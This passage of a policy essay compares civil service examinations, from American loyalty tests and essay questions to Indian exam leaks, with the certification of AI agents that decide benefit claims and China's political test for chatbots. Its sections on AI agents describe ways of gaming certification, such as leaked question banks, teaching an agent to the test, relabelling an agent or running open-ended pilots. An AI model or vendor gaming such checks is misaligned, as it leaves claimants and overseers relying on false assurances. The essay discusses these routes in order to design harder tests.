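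The Chance to Compete Act of December 2024 directed agencies to prefer objective assessments. OPM's hiring plan of May 2025 bars agencies from using self-ratings to rank candidates. The plan also introduced an essay question on the president's priorities. Every competitive hire above the lowest grades now requires a technical assessment. Many agencies use USA Hire, OPM's set of online tests for more than 400 kinds of job. According to Peters, USA Hire issued about 26,000 assessments in June 2025 and about 262,000 in June 2026.

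OPM is a party to this dispute. It was the defendant in the lawsuit, it runs USA Hire, and its position has changed with the administration in power. It defended PACE in 1979 and agreed to abolish it in 1981. In January 2000 its director called a report against Outstanding Scholar "wrong" (Lachance, 2000, *Statement by OPM Director, Janice R. Lachance*), but OPM now cites that report with approval. Luevano, who has also defended the decree, says that 70 percent of those who used Outstanding Scholar were white, as proof that the decree did not help only minorities (Payton, *Luévano Consent Decree determined in 1981 written civil service test unfair*). Peters uses a similar figure as proof that it failed.

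USA Hire has grown, but the number of assessments issued does not show how many people were hired, and Peters gives no figures on how well recent recruits have performed. Peters also claims that a larger share of federal recruits than ever now passes a validated assessment, but does not give the share. Many posts remain outside the competitive system. OPM's *Excepted Service Hiring Authorities* (2020) found that agencies had filled about 55 percent of positions in their most important occupations through exceptions to that system.

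### What lies outside an AI agent's test

Certifiers of AI agents should expect authority to move to whatever the test doesn't cover. This is an inference from how American officials behaved, and software buyers may not share a party boss's motives. But self-assessment spread without anyone needing a corrupt motive, because it was cheap, quick and legally safe. The same qualities would attract a benefits office with a backlog.

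If a legislature required certification for any AI agent that decides benefit claims, an office could call its system an "assistant", let it draft every decision and give an official 40 seconds to approve each one. This is much like changing a job title in Burlington. The law should therefore apply to any system whose output usually settles what a claimant receives, whatever the office calls it.

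An office could also run an uncertified agent as a "pilot". Trials on real claims are useful, but Outstanding Scholar was also meant to be temporary, and agencies were still using it 20 years later. A pilot should have a maximum number of claims and a closing date that the office can't extend by itself.

The easiest way around a test would be to accept a vendor's declaration that its product is accurate and fair. The vendor would be rating itself while seeking the contract, and good and bad vendors would give much the same answers. Examiners can use a declaration to decide what to check, but they should not award any marks for it.

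Certification should also cover the people who control the agent. Whoever writes its instructions and decides which claims it must refer to an official could have as much influence over the results as a customs collector had. The certificate should specify the instructions and referral rules, and lapse if anyone changes them without a new test.

Even a good rule will fail if complying takes 18 months, because offices will look for a way around it. Offices that handle the same kind of claim could share the cost of one test. Each office should also publish how many of its decisions came from certified agents, other software and officials.

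## The United States: testing civil servants for loyalty

The Pendleton Act barred examiners from asking candidates about their politics. In 1947 the federal government nevertheless began checking its whole civilian workforce for disloyalty, and in 2025 it began asking applicants how they would help with the president's agenda. Separating three things that people call loyalty helps in judging either measure.

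Loyalty in a civil servant can mean three things. The first is obedience to law, which an official violates by selling secrets or plotting to overthrow the constitution. The second is willingness to carry out lawful policy, as when a benefits officer applies a new income limit that she thinks is too strict. The third is agreement with the ruler, which concerns what an official thinks.

A clerk who voted against the president may apply all the president's rules correctly, and a devoted supporter may break the law to please the president. A government is entitled to obedience and willingness from all its staff, but their agreement is useful to it only if officials who agree also behave better, and the government would have to show that they do.

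### The programme of 1947

Several espionage cases involving federal workers came to light after the Second World War, and in 1946 the Republicans won control of Congress on a platform that stressed anticommunism. Under this pressure, President Harry Truman issued *Executive Order 9835* in March 1947. It required a loyalty investigation of everyone entering the civilian service, which had about two million workers, and made each agency head responsible for removing disloyal employees.

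*The Administrative Law of McCarthyism* (Handler, 2026) reconstructs how the programme worked from the archives of the Loyalty Review Board, which oversaw it. Investigators checked the files of the FBI, military intelligence and local police, among others. If they found anything "derogatory", they opened a full investigation. An accused employee received written charges and could bring a lawyer and witnesses to a hearing before a board in the employee's own agency. An employee who lost could appeal to the head of the agency and then to the Review Board.

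The order did not define disloyalty. The Review Board limited it to present support for changing the government by force or other unconstitutional means, so a civil servant could want a different economic system without being disloyal. Membership of a group on the attorney general's list of subversive organisations counted as evidence but usually did not settle a case. The Board's definition kept the inquiry close to a test of obedience to the law, but some members of Congress wanted political agreement as well. Senator Alexander Wiley, for instance, warned against "men of leftist thinking" who were not devoted to private enterprise.

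The standard of proof was also unclear. The order allowed dismissal if there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that an employee was disloyal. Seth Richardson, the Review Board's chairman, first took this to mean that employees had to prove their loyalty beyond a reasonable doubt. A colleague pointed out that the drafters had meant to make dismissal harder than it had been during the war. The Board then decided to allow dismissal only if the evidence as a whole made disloyalty more likely than not.

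Congress complained that the Board cleared too many people. In 1950 Hiram Bingham, a former senator, replaced Richardson and argued that the standard protected a few "very dangerous persons". Truman's *Executive Order 10241* (1951) lowered it to "a reasonable doubt" about a person's loyalty. An employee whom a board thought 20 percent likely to be disloyal could now lose the job, which the old standard would have prevented.

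Figures Handler collected from official reports suggest that the change mattered. The Review Board ruled against the employee in 42 percent of cases decided in 1949 and 1950, and in 68 percent from 1951 to 1953. The cases against employees may have been stronger in the later period, but the Board had also replaced its chairman and lowered its standard because politicians wanted more dismissals, which comes close to examiner capture.

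John Service, a diplomat, lost his job in 1951 when the Board found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty after the State Department had cleared him. The Supreme Court overturned the dismissal in 1957 because the department had broken its own rules.

### Accusers without names

Much of the evidence came from people the accused could not question. The FBI kept its informants' names secret, and the Review Board had no power to make anyone testify. The Board did let the agency boards ask FBI agents how reliable an informant was, and it told them to consider why a non-confidential witness had failed to appear. It also entitled employees to the names of people they had allegedly associated with.

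These rules gave a careful board some protection against gossip. But an employee who did not know the informant's identity could hardly show that the informant held a grudge or had confused two people with similar names.

### What the programme found

Over the life of the programme, investigators checked about five million people. Agency boards handled 13,086 cases from 1948 to 1953.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
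|---|---|---|
| Agency ruled for the employee | 10,116 | 77.3% |
| Employee resigned before a decision | 2,162 | 16.5% |
| Agency ruled against the employee | 210 | 1.6% |

Most of the remaining cases were still open when the government published its figures. The Review Board ruled against 234 people, including some whose own agencies had cleared them.

Other counts are higher. By the end of April 1951, the Review Board had announced 308 dismissals and 3,103 resignations during investigation, according to *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (1951), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Handler puts the totals at about 2,700 dismissals and 2,000 to 12,000 resignations, although the official figures show only 200 to 300 findings of disloyalty. The larger dismissal total may include people removed as security risks under other rules.

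An employee could be found disloyal without having spied for anyone. Most of those dismissed held fairly junior posts, and at one point Congress heard that the State Department had not found a single employee disloyal. The Review Board cleared William Remington, a government economist who was later accused of spying for the Soviet Union. Cases like his increased the pressure to lower the standard of proof, even though doing so was bound to catch more innocent people.

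Investigations harmed even the employees they cleared. Lloyd Garrison, a former head of the National Labor Relations Board, said that even a man who got his job back was "deeply damaged for a long, long time to come". Historians have argued that many officials who were never investigated stopped pressing for policies that might look suspicious. The size of this effect is hard to establish because advice that officials withheld left few records. If the effect was large, the programme worsened the advice the government received in order to remove a few hundred people. Related checks for "security risks" also drove out gay and lesbian employees.

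Handler finds that the programme had a benefit its supporters did not intend, which was to leave civil servants with stronger legal rights against dismissal than before. To keep the hearings fair, the Review Board wrote rules on evidence and appeals, and courts later enforced similar protections in other disputes between the government and its staff.

### Why most of the people flagged are loyal

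Even an honest board with a good test would have had trouble identifying disloyal employees, because they are rare. Suppose 10 of an agency's 10,000 employees are disloyal, and a test catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 16 percent of the 9,990 loyal employees, or about 1,598 people.

share of flagged employees who are disloyal = 8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) = 0.005

Only half of one percent of those flagged are disloyal, and the other 1,598 are loyal employees under suspicion. The test still gives the agency some information, because a flagged employee is five times as likely to be disloyal as one picked at random, but that likelihood is still very small because so few employees are disloyal to begin with.

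These figures match an example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, the National Research Council's 2003 report on whether lie detectors can find spies, in which 1,606 of 10,000 employees fail the test, including 8 of the 10 spies. The council also calculated that if examiners accused people less readily, about 40 employees would fail, but only 2 of the spies would be among them. Whatever threshold the agency chooses, it either suspects a large number of loyal people or misses most of the spies.

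For half of the flagged employees to be disloyal, a test that catches 8 of the 10 disloyal employees could wrongly flag only 8 of the 9,990 loyal ones, an error rate of 0.08 percent. Even if a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it flags about 6 of the 8 disloyal employees again, along with 256 loyal ones, so 98 percent of those who fail both tests are loyal. In the loyalty programme the errors were not independent, because the hearing often relied on the same FBI report that had started the case. A false rumour could therefore count against an employee at both stages.

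The programme's record looks much like this example. Among employees who went through a hearing, agencies cleared 48 for every one they ruled against. This ratio does not measure the boards' accuracy, because nobody knew who was disloyal.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that looks for fraud in benefit claims. If one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent and the agent makes errors at the rates above, 199 of every 200 claimants it flags are honest, because fraud is so rare. An office that stopped payment on every flagged claim would stop paying these honest claimants too. A certifier should therefore ask what share of flagged claims are fraudulent, as well as what share of frauds the agent catches.

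### The essay question of 2025

OPM's hiring plan of May 2025 added four short essays to applications for most federal jobs above the lowest grades. One asked how applicants would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities" in the job. Applicants also had to choose one or two orders or policies they found "significant" and explain how to implement them. According to AFGE's *Complaint* (2025), filed by the American Federation of Government Employees and two other unions, the question appeared in applications for jobs as meat cutters, laundry workers and practical nurses.

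Critics called it a loyalty test, and OPM softened its guidance the following month. In a new memo, OPM told managers not to score the answers and to treat them like a cover letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires* (2025). The memo prohibited any "ideological litmus test" and said agencies would not screen out applicants who left the essays blank. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, later said that the essays were optional and that hiring decisions "cannot consider political or ideological beliefs", according to Kullgren's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring* (2025).

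This defence has some weight, because the guidance did prohibit what the critics feared. But the unions noted that, under the same guidance, hiring managers and political appointees were to review the answers. There was little reason to collect the answers if they were to have no influence, and they could influence hiring without being scored, just as cover letters, which employers don't usually score, can decide who gets an interview.

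The question was also less optional in practice than under OPM's guidance. FEDmanager's *Federal Unions Escalate Challenge Over OPM Hiring Essays* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the unions told the court that applicants could not skip it. An OPM official replied that the software made the question optional by default and that any agency requiring an answer was acting against OPM's guidance. Applicants to such an agency would still have had to write an essay.

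### The unions' lawsuit

The three unions sued in Boston on 6 November 2025, arguing that the question violated the First Amendment by making applicants express political views. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the practice while the case continued. The government replied in December that there was no evidence the question hurt anybody's chances, according to Law360's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO et al v. Kupor et al*.

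After months without a decision, the unions asked a federal appeals court in June 2026 to order the judge to rule, complaining that the district court had "failed to act at all", according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Worker Unions Ask Court to Force Loyalty Question Ruling* (2026). OnLabor's *July 2, 2026* (2026) reports that the appeals court refused later that month.

The question had appeared in about 5,800 job postings when the unions sued, more than 33,000 by April 2026 and about 48,000 by June. By September, the unions' lawyers said the total was over 70,000.

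On 11 September 2026 Judge George O'Toole blocked the question. According to Raymond (2026), in *US judge blocks Trump administration’s ‘loyalty’ question for job applicants*, he reasoned that union members had reasonably understood the question as an attempt to learn their politics, and that the unions were likely to show that the government had no legitimate interest in applicants' political beliefs. This reasoning did not require proof that any agency had rejected anyone because of an essay.

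O'Toole found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*). The ruling is also preliminary. AFSCME (2026), one of the three unions, described its victory as only "for now" because the case was still moving forward.

### What an essay reveals about allegiance

Even if such a question were legal, the answers would be poor evidence of who supported the president. Applicants know who is asking and can guess which answer is wanted, so most opponents who need the job will praise an executive order, as supporters will.

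Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of applicants support the president's agenda. If 95 percent of supporters write an enthusiastic essay and 85 percent of the others do too, the share of supporters among the enthusiastic applicants is:

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.32

Reading the essays has raised the proportion of supporters from 30 percent to 32 percent. The essay fails because supporters and non-supporters write much the same thing, just as a sceptic in Ming China could write an orthodox examination essay. The difficulty in 1947 was that disloyalty was too rare to find, whereas disagreement with a president is common.

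The essay could still change who gets hired by affecting who applies. Some union members said they had not applied for jobs they wanted because they would not state their views, while others wrote an essay because they feared a blank answer would count against them. The question is therefore likely to deter people who dislike pretending, including supporters of the president who think politics has no place in an application. An employer that needs honest advice has reason to want such people. No one knows how many stayed away, since they do not appear among the applicants.

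### Officials who carry out policies they dislike

Supporters of asking civil servants a political question have a serious argument. Voters choose a president to carry out a programme, and a president can do little without the staff who write the rules and pay the grants. Appointees from Trump's first term complained that career officials had withheld information, delayed work they disliked and leaked to Congress and the press. If such conduct is common, an election changes less than voters intended.

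The Supreme Court considered a version of this argument in *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), where a governor had allegedly reserved state jobs for Republicans. As *Trump's 'Merit Hiring Plan' Has a First Amendment Problem* (Ascher and Harris, 2025) explains, the court answered that a government can secure loyal implementation by choosing certain senior officials for their political views, and can demote or dismiss other employees whose work is deficient. The president already fills about 4,000 political posts in an executive branch of about 2.2 million people. Those appointees can give orders and check whether their staff follow them.

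The argument shows that civil servants must be willing to carry out lawful policy, but not that they must agree with it. A nurse or a laundry worker can do everything the government needs without finding any executive order significant. The question is more relevant to a policy analyst, who may have to turn an order into a plan. Even then, an examiner could ask applicants to plan how to carry out an assigned order and grade how well the plan would work, without asking which orders they valued.

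The court's answer is weak because it relies on supervision. Officials can easily disguise delay as caution, and the critics say that civil service law makes dismissal too difficult. If they are right, the remedy is to set clear deadlines and make it easier to remove people who refuse lawful instructions. An entrance essay won't identify these people, because somebody who plans to obstruct the government has every reason to write a good one. Officials also need a safe way to object before a decision is final, or managers will mistake honest warnings for resistance, as some did in the 1940s and 1950s.

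An examiner can test willingness more directly in an AI agent than in a person. The examiner can give the agent a set of benefit claims, change the income limit, give it the same claims again and count how many decisions follow the new limit. This would be more useful to the office than asking the agent what it thinks of the limit. The test is separate from the federal rules on political neutrality in AI models. It should also include an unlawful instruction, such as an order to refuse every claim from one district, because an agent that obeys such an order is unfit to hold public authority, even if it is willing.

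## India today: leaked papers, impostors and years of preparation

India kept the competitive examinations that Britain had introduced. The angriest disputes there are about whether somebody sold the questions, while the American disputes are about what an examiner may ask. The Statesman's *Testing times* (2025) reports that 22 million people a year apply for 100,000 central government jobs, so about one in 200 succeeds. sheets.works' *Fifty exams that leaked* (2026), a private archive of exam fraud, cites a parliamentary answer that puts the rate at three in 1,000. The states hold further examinations for their own posts.

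### Why a paper is worth stealing

A government job is worth much more than its salary. Mangal (2024), in *How Much Are Government Jobs in Developing Countries Worth?*, inferred that value from the behaviour of 147 candidates preparing for civil service examinations in the city of Pune. Benefits other than the wage made up at least two-thirds of the total, so these candidates valued the job at no less than three times its pay. Candidates probably value the job more than most people do, but they are also the people who might buy a leaked paper. Nigam (2026), in *Why India's youth compete fiercely for government jobs*, argues that the competition reflects a shortage of secure work elsewhere.

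Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job is worth 10 million rupees over a career and that seeing the paper raises a candidate's chance from 0.5 percent to 50 percent. The paper is then worth:

(0.50 − 0.005) × 10 million = 4.95 million rupees

Real prices are roughly this high. Police in the state of Jharkhand allege that a government employee led a ring that manipulated recruitment examinations and charged up to 2.5 million rupees for a final selection (Sen 2026, *Jharkhand JPSC Exam Row*). The police put the ring's earnings at nearly 250 million rupees, or about 100 selections at the top price.

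Selling leaked papers is also more profitable than impersonation. An impostor can sit for only one candidate at a time, while a ring can copy a paper for hundreds of buyers at almost no cost. The ring still has to limit its sales, because each extra buyer might talk and too many would end up competing for the same posts.

### Vyapam: impostors and insiders

India's best-known examination fraud is named after Vyapam, the examining board of the state of Madhya Pradesh. The board tested applicants for medical colleges and for state jobs such as police constable. The fraud became a national scandal in 2013, after police in Indore arrested impostors who had come to sit the medical test for other people.

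Investigators found three main methods of cheating. Some candidates sent an impostor. Others sat next to a paid expert and copied the answers, which required someone at the board to arrange the seating. A third group left answers blank, and insiders filled them in or raised the marks afterwards. Police arrested the board's examination controller and its senior computer analyst.

A guard checking faces at the door could have stopped the impostors. Neither supervision in the examination hall nor blind marking could have stopped the insiders, because they changed the results after the marking.

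The prosecutions were slow and incomplete. According to sheets.works, the case moved forward only because the Supreme Court transferred it in 2015 from the state to the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the federal investigating agency. In 2017 the court upheld the cancellation of more than 600 medical admissions. In 2019 a trial court sentenced 31 people over a police constable examination, most of them to seven years. Cancelling the admissions probably protected the public more than the prison sentences did, because it removed people who had never shown that they could do the work. But many of them had been admitted years earlier.

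### The leak of May 2026

The biggest recent leak involved NEET-UG, the national admission test for medical degrees. It isn't a recruitment examination, but the same law covers both kinds of test, and investigators have described in unusual detail how the questions leaked.

About 2.2 million people sat the test on 3 May 2026. That evening a chemistry teacher in Rajasthan noticed that the paper resembled a "guess paper" already in circulation and wrote to the authorities. The government cancelled the test on 12 May, and about two million people sat it again on 21 June.

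The CBI alleges that three subject experts working for the National Testing Agency, which runs the test, leaked the questions. Their job was to translate and proofread the paper, according to IANS's *NEET-UG 2026 paper leak* (2026). The New Indian Express' *NTA experts turned conspirators* (2026) reports that the questions allegedly passed from the experts through coaching operators and brokers to candidates, who received them by phone several days before the test. One of the accused allegedly handed over original school certificates and a signed blank cheque. Jha's *NEET UG 2026 paper leak* reports that the court heard the experts got the questions out because nobody searched them when they left the confidential section. In November 2026 all 14 defendants pleaded not guilty, and the judge set the trial to begin on 25 November.

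The cancellation set off protests in Delhi, led by a satirical movement called the Cockroach Janta Party. The Straits Times' *Leaked exams, dashed dreams* (2026) describes a 25-year-old protester whose parents had voted for Prime Minister Narendra Modi three times and whose brother had lost his result. The education minister resigned on 25 July. The protests spread to recruitment exams. In August, police in Bihar used water cannon on a march against alleged leaks in a civil service examination, according to CNA's *Indian police use water cannon at new protest over test paper leaks* (2026).

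Much of the harm from a leak falls on honest candidates, because a retest makes them prepare again and letting the result stand rewards the cheats. Newslaundry's *10 years, 89 paper leak cases, 48 retests* (2024) counted 89 leaks in a decade, mostly in tests for teaching and police jobs. The authorities held at least 48 retests, but in 18 cases they neither cancelled nor repeated the test.

### From the candidate's desk to the examining body

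Leaks are an old problem, but they seem to have become the main form of fraud. In 1997 a coaching class worked through seven of the 17 questions in a national engineering mathematics paper before the test, according to ThePrint's *Complicit officials, fragile supply chain, gangs on the lookout*. The Wire's *India's Exam Fraud Bubble* presents an activist group's count of 220 incidents since 2005, in which leaks rose from about 32 percent of cases before 2015 to 70 percent afterwards. The group built this rough count with AI tools from press reports and court orders, and the article wrongly says that the government cancelled the 2026 medical test before anyone sat it. Some of the rise may also come from journalists reporting leaks more readily than they once did.

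The shift makes sense all the same. Identity checks and cameras make it harder to cheat in the hall, but they do nothing about a translator or a printer. Business Today's *The great Indian examination heist* (2026) blames what it calls the "single-secret model", in which an examining body prepares one paper well in advance and moves it through a long chain of people, rooms, vehicles and contractors. If each of *n* people with access has an independent chance *p* of leaking the paper, the chance that at least one does so is:

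1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person who handles an exam paper has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak is 5 percent with 50 people and 39 percent with 500. The paper is very unsafe with 500 people even though nearly all of them are honest.

Hiring contractors to run exams adds another party that must be trusted. SATHEE's *Assessment Firms with Murky Records Continue to Secure Contracts Despite Controversies*, a news summary on an Indian exam-preparation site, reports that a central government body blacklisted one testing company in 2020, but that the company still ran a teacher test in Madhya Pradesh two years later, and cheating occurred again.

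ThePrint's *Paper leak* reports that a Rajasthan High Court judge found six former members of the state's public service commission responsible for the leak of a 2021 police examination. Usually, though, police arrest clerks, printers and candidates, while the heads of examining bodies resign or move to another post. In an exception mentioned by The Wire, a court convicted a railway recruitment chairman.

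Officials disagree about the remedy. An expert panel wanted to move tests such as NEET-UG online, with biometric checks on candidates. A parliamentary committee preferred pen and paper, and would allow computer tests only in government-run centres. Computer tests can remove the risk of leaks during printing and transport, but they introduce new risks from programmers and private test centres.

### What the law punishes

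Parliament passed the Public Examinations (Prevention of Unfair Means) Act in 2024. It lists 15 offences, including leaking papers and setting up fake examination websites. Candidates who cheat only for themselves face the examining body's penalties instead of prosecution, according to *Explained*, a newspaper guide to the law. *The Leaflet* explains that a testing company also commits an offence if it fails to report cheating, and must pay back a share of the examination's cost.

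Parliament increased the penalties after the 2026 protests. *The Public Examinations (Prevention of Unfair Means) Amendment Bill, 2026*, an analysis by the Indian research institute PRS, compares the two versions of the law.

| Offender | Act of 2024 | Amendment of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 3 to 5 years in prison, fine up to 1 million rupees | 5 to 10 years, fine up to 5 million |
| Testing company | Fine up to 10 million, four-year ban | Fine up to 50 million, eight-year ban |
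| Managers of a company involved | 3 to 10 years, fine of 10 million | 5 to 10 years, fine of 50 million |
| Organised ring | 5 to 10 years, fine of at least 10 million | 7 to 10 years, fine of at least 100 million |

The 2024 law did not prevent the 2026 leak, and the government's own factsheet, PIB's *Stronger Law, Safer Exams* (2026), concedes that leaks have continued. The law may have deterred some leaks, but nobody can tell, because India keeps no official register of them, and in June 2026 a parliamentary panel had to ask the National Testing Agency to define a leak.

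Weak enforcement is a more obvious problem than light sentences. The Indian Express studied 45 large leaks between 2002 and 2025 and counted 1,658 arrests and 18 convictions, or 1.1 convictions per 100 arrests, according to sheets.works. If everyone convicted served five years, the average sentence per person arrested would be about 20 days, and doubling the sentence would add only another 20. The true average could turn out higher because many cases are still open and some suspects spend a long time in custody before trial. But cases can wait many years to be tried. ThePrint's *Not a single exam malpractice case tried in 23 years* (2026) reports 26 CBI cases waiting in Delhi courts, the oldest from 2003. Of the 45 people charged over the 2024 medical test, 44 were on bail in July 2026 and no trial had begun, according to Deeksha's *As Modi promises fast-track courts* (2026).

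The amendment therefore gives investigators two months and trial courts three, and requires each state to designate a special court. PRS doubts that the deadlines will hold. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the law cannot set an outer limit for criminal proceedings, and investigators face no consequence for missing their deadline. India already has special courts for sexual offences against children, where the average trial takes from 257 days in Andhra Pradesh to 1,717 in Delhi. Lawyers also disagree about whether the new courts can take the older cases. The 2026 defendants did reach court within months, which is an improvement if other cases move as quickly.

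### A hiring freeze in Tamil Nadu

Even an honest examination has downsides for those who fail it. FEE, an American free-market foundation, reports that one to two million people apply for government jobs each year in the southern state of Tamil Nadu alone. Do their years of study make them more useful to other employers?

*The long-run costs of highly competitive exams for government jobs* (Mangal, 2024) studies those costs using a hiring freeze in Tamil Nadu. In November 2001 a financial crisis led the state to stop recruiting for most administrative posts, though not for doctors, teachers or police constables. The freeze lasted until July 2006 and removed 86 percent of the usual vacancies. Mangal's 2022 draft reports an average of 2,109 vacancies a year before the freeze and 302 during it.

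About as many people applied during the freeze as before it, although few posts were on offer, so each vacancy attracted roughly four times as many applicants. Nobody knew when the freeze would end, and anyone who stopped studying risked falling behind those who continued. With fewer examinations, over-optimistic candidates also had fewer results to show them that they were unlikely to pass.

Mangal studied male graduates, because few women in India were in paid work and their earnings would have been hard to interpret. The men most exposed to the freeze were 17 to 21 in 2001 and due to graduate during it. Mangal compared them with earlier graduates in Tamil Nadu and with graduates in the rest of India, using the same difference-in-differences method as the Song study.

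The share of exposed graduates in work fell by 9.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 17.7), from a base of 73 percent. Unemployment accounted for about half of the fall, and enrolment in further education, where many candidates wait for the next examination, for most of the rest. The freeze removed vacancies equal to at most 0.6 percent of any group's jobs, too few to explain the fall directly. Employment did not change among men with too little schooling to sit the examinations, so a general slump in the state is an unlikely cause. When the comparison includes only neighbouring states, the fall is 7.1 points and could be due to chance.

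### What the preparation was worth

A different survey, from 2014 to 2019, shows how these men were doing about a decade after the freeze.

| Outcome | Average | Difference for exposed graduates | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a government job | 11.9% | −5.2 points | Yes |
| Gives his occupation as "unoccupied" | 1.4% | +2.2 points | Yes |
| Married | 94.4% | −9.8 points | Yes |
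| Lives with parents or grandparents | 38.3% | +9.3 points | Yes |
| Lives with a worker aged 55 or over | 5.9% | +7.8 points | Yes |
| Household spending per earner | – | About 11% lower | Marginally |
| Labour income | – | About 6% higher | No |

If preparation had built general skills, men who had prepared longer should have earned more in other jobs. Mangal found no clear rise in their income, and household spending per earner seems to have fallen. Older relatives put off retirement, apparently to make up the difference. Mangal concludes that highly competitive examinations lead many people to make "ultimately unproductive" investments.

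The long-run evidence is weaker than the evidence on employment during the freeze. The income estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial gain or loss, and a more direct measure of employment shows no lasting effect. The marriage figure comes from only 471 men. The fall in government jobs is about ten times what the lost vacancies would explain, which suggests that the survey may include too many of the men who did badly. The survey also compares the exposed men with men up to 18 years older, so part of the gap could reflect age if family life develops differently in Tamil Nadu than elsewhere.

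The study also can't separate the effect of learning nothing useful from the harm done by years without a job. A man might have learned something valuable, but the gap in his work record could still have put off employers. In either case he lost years of work, and there is little sign that the preparation benefited him later. The data don't show whether preparation makes the successful candidates better officials.

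Mangal suggests that states hold examinations on a regular timetable, so that candidates find out sooner where they stand. This would cost little and leave the content of the test unchanged.

### An apprenticeship instead of a single test

The economist Karthik Muralidharan proposed a larger change in 2015. Young people would spend several years as paid apprentices in schools, clinics or police stations, working under regular staff and periodically training in classrooms. They would leave with a qualification and get extra credit for their service when they applied for permanent posts. Selection could still include a written test, but would no longer depend on it alone.

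The proposal addresses both of India's problems. Unsuccessful apprentices would have taught children or helped patients instead of memorising facts for a test, and a cheating ring can't sell three years of work the way it sells a leaked exam paper. Some evidence also suggests that inexpensive recruits can do the job. In an experiment by Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman in Andhra Pradesh, pupils learned more in schools that received an extra teacher on a short contract, although such teachers had less training and earned about a fifth of the regular salary.

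But a supervisor who rates an apprentice knows the apprentice's name, family and caste. Relying on these ratings would bring back the discretion that the Song court took away from local officials, and a ring that now bribes a translator could bribe a headmaster instead. Using several supervisors and checking their ratings against what pupils learned would reduce these risks but not remove them.

Governments might also keep apprentices as cheap labour and leave permanent posts empty. Apprentices could organise and demand permanent jobs regardless of their record, as temporary teachers in several Indian states have done. If there were too few apprenticeships, the scramble for jobs would become a scramble for apprenticeships. Apprenticeships seem best suited to jobs with many openings and results that outsiders can check, such as primary teaching, and less suited to a small group of senior administrators.

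### Question banks and preparation for AI agents

An examining body that keeps all its test cases for AI agents in one bank has the same weakness as the National Testing Agency. One employee or contractor could give the whole bank to a vendor, and every certificate based on it would be in doubt. Such a leak might also stay hidden for longer than the 2026 leak, which came to light because a teacher noticed a document in wide circulation. A vendor with a stolen bank would have no reason to pass it on. Questions can also leak into a model's training data without theft.

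The examining body could divide its cases between teams that cannot see each other's work, and choose the final set only on the day of the test. It should also keep a reserve that no contractor has handled. If an agent scores much better on the ordinary bank than on the reserve, the examiners have reason to suspect a leak. Retesting is far easier than it was in India, because two million people don't have to travel to a hall again, so the body can cancel a result on suspicion without waiting for a conviction.

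The Tamil Nadu study is relevant to how vendors prepare AI agents for a certification test. Vendors have limited time and money, and whatever they spend on raising a score does not reduce errors on real claims unless the test closely resembles the work. If the test consists of tidy multiple-choice questions about benefits law, a vendor will improve the agent's answers to those questions, which may not help claimants with missing payslips.

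An apprenticeship is more practical for an AI agent than for a person, since it would be a long supervised trial on real claims. The Indian objection about temporary teachers still applies in another form. After relying on an agent's drafts for a year, an office may find it hard to stop using the agent, whatever its record. The office should therefore write down, before the trial starts, how many errors will end it.

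## China and the United States: political tests for AI models

India's examiners try to stop candidates from seeing the questions early, but preventing leaks is not enough when a government tests an AI model's politics, because a model can give the wanted answer without having seen the questions. China requires public chatbots to pass a test of their answers, with numerical pass marks. The United States requires companies to keep the language models they sell to federal agencies truthful and politically neutral, but it sets no test. Neither rule certifies an AI agent to exercise public authority, though both apply to software the kind of political scrutiny that governments have applied to clerks.

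### How the Chinese test works

In 2023 China required every generative AI service to uphold "Socialist Core Values" (Global Voices, *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system*, 2025). A company could hardly tell from that phrase whether its chatbot would pass. In February 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, published a checklist and thresholds in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The document lists 31 risks, many of them largely unrelated to politics, such as copyright infringement and age discrimination. Eight count as violations of the core values. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the image of the state, but also promoting terrorism or pornography.

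A national standard with the same thresholds, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), describes random sampling from each of three question banks.

| Questions | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to provoke one of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
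| Ones the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Ones the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The first bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that concern core values or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others. People mark one sample of the answers and software marks another, and the model must reach 90 percent on both. Press accounts of a "2,000-question exam" confuse the size of the bank with that of the test. Companies are supposed to update the banks every month.

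The legal force of these numbers has changed. TC260 put them in the main text of its document. A draft of the national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), moved them to an appendix marked "for reference". The final version returned the 90 percent rule to the main text and left the question banks, samples and refusal limits in the appendix. The American translators doubt that China can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But before launching a public service, a company must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and registration requires submitting a test set. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

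The third test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse every question. A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so such a model would get full marks on the first two tests. It would fail the third, whose questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" as well as harmless subjects such as geography. The company therefore has to make its model say something acceptable about politics.

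The samples are large enough to give a fairly precise score. For a model that gives acceptable answers to 88 percent of the questions in the first bank, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about:

√(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 1,000) = 0.010

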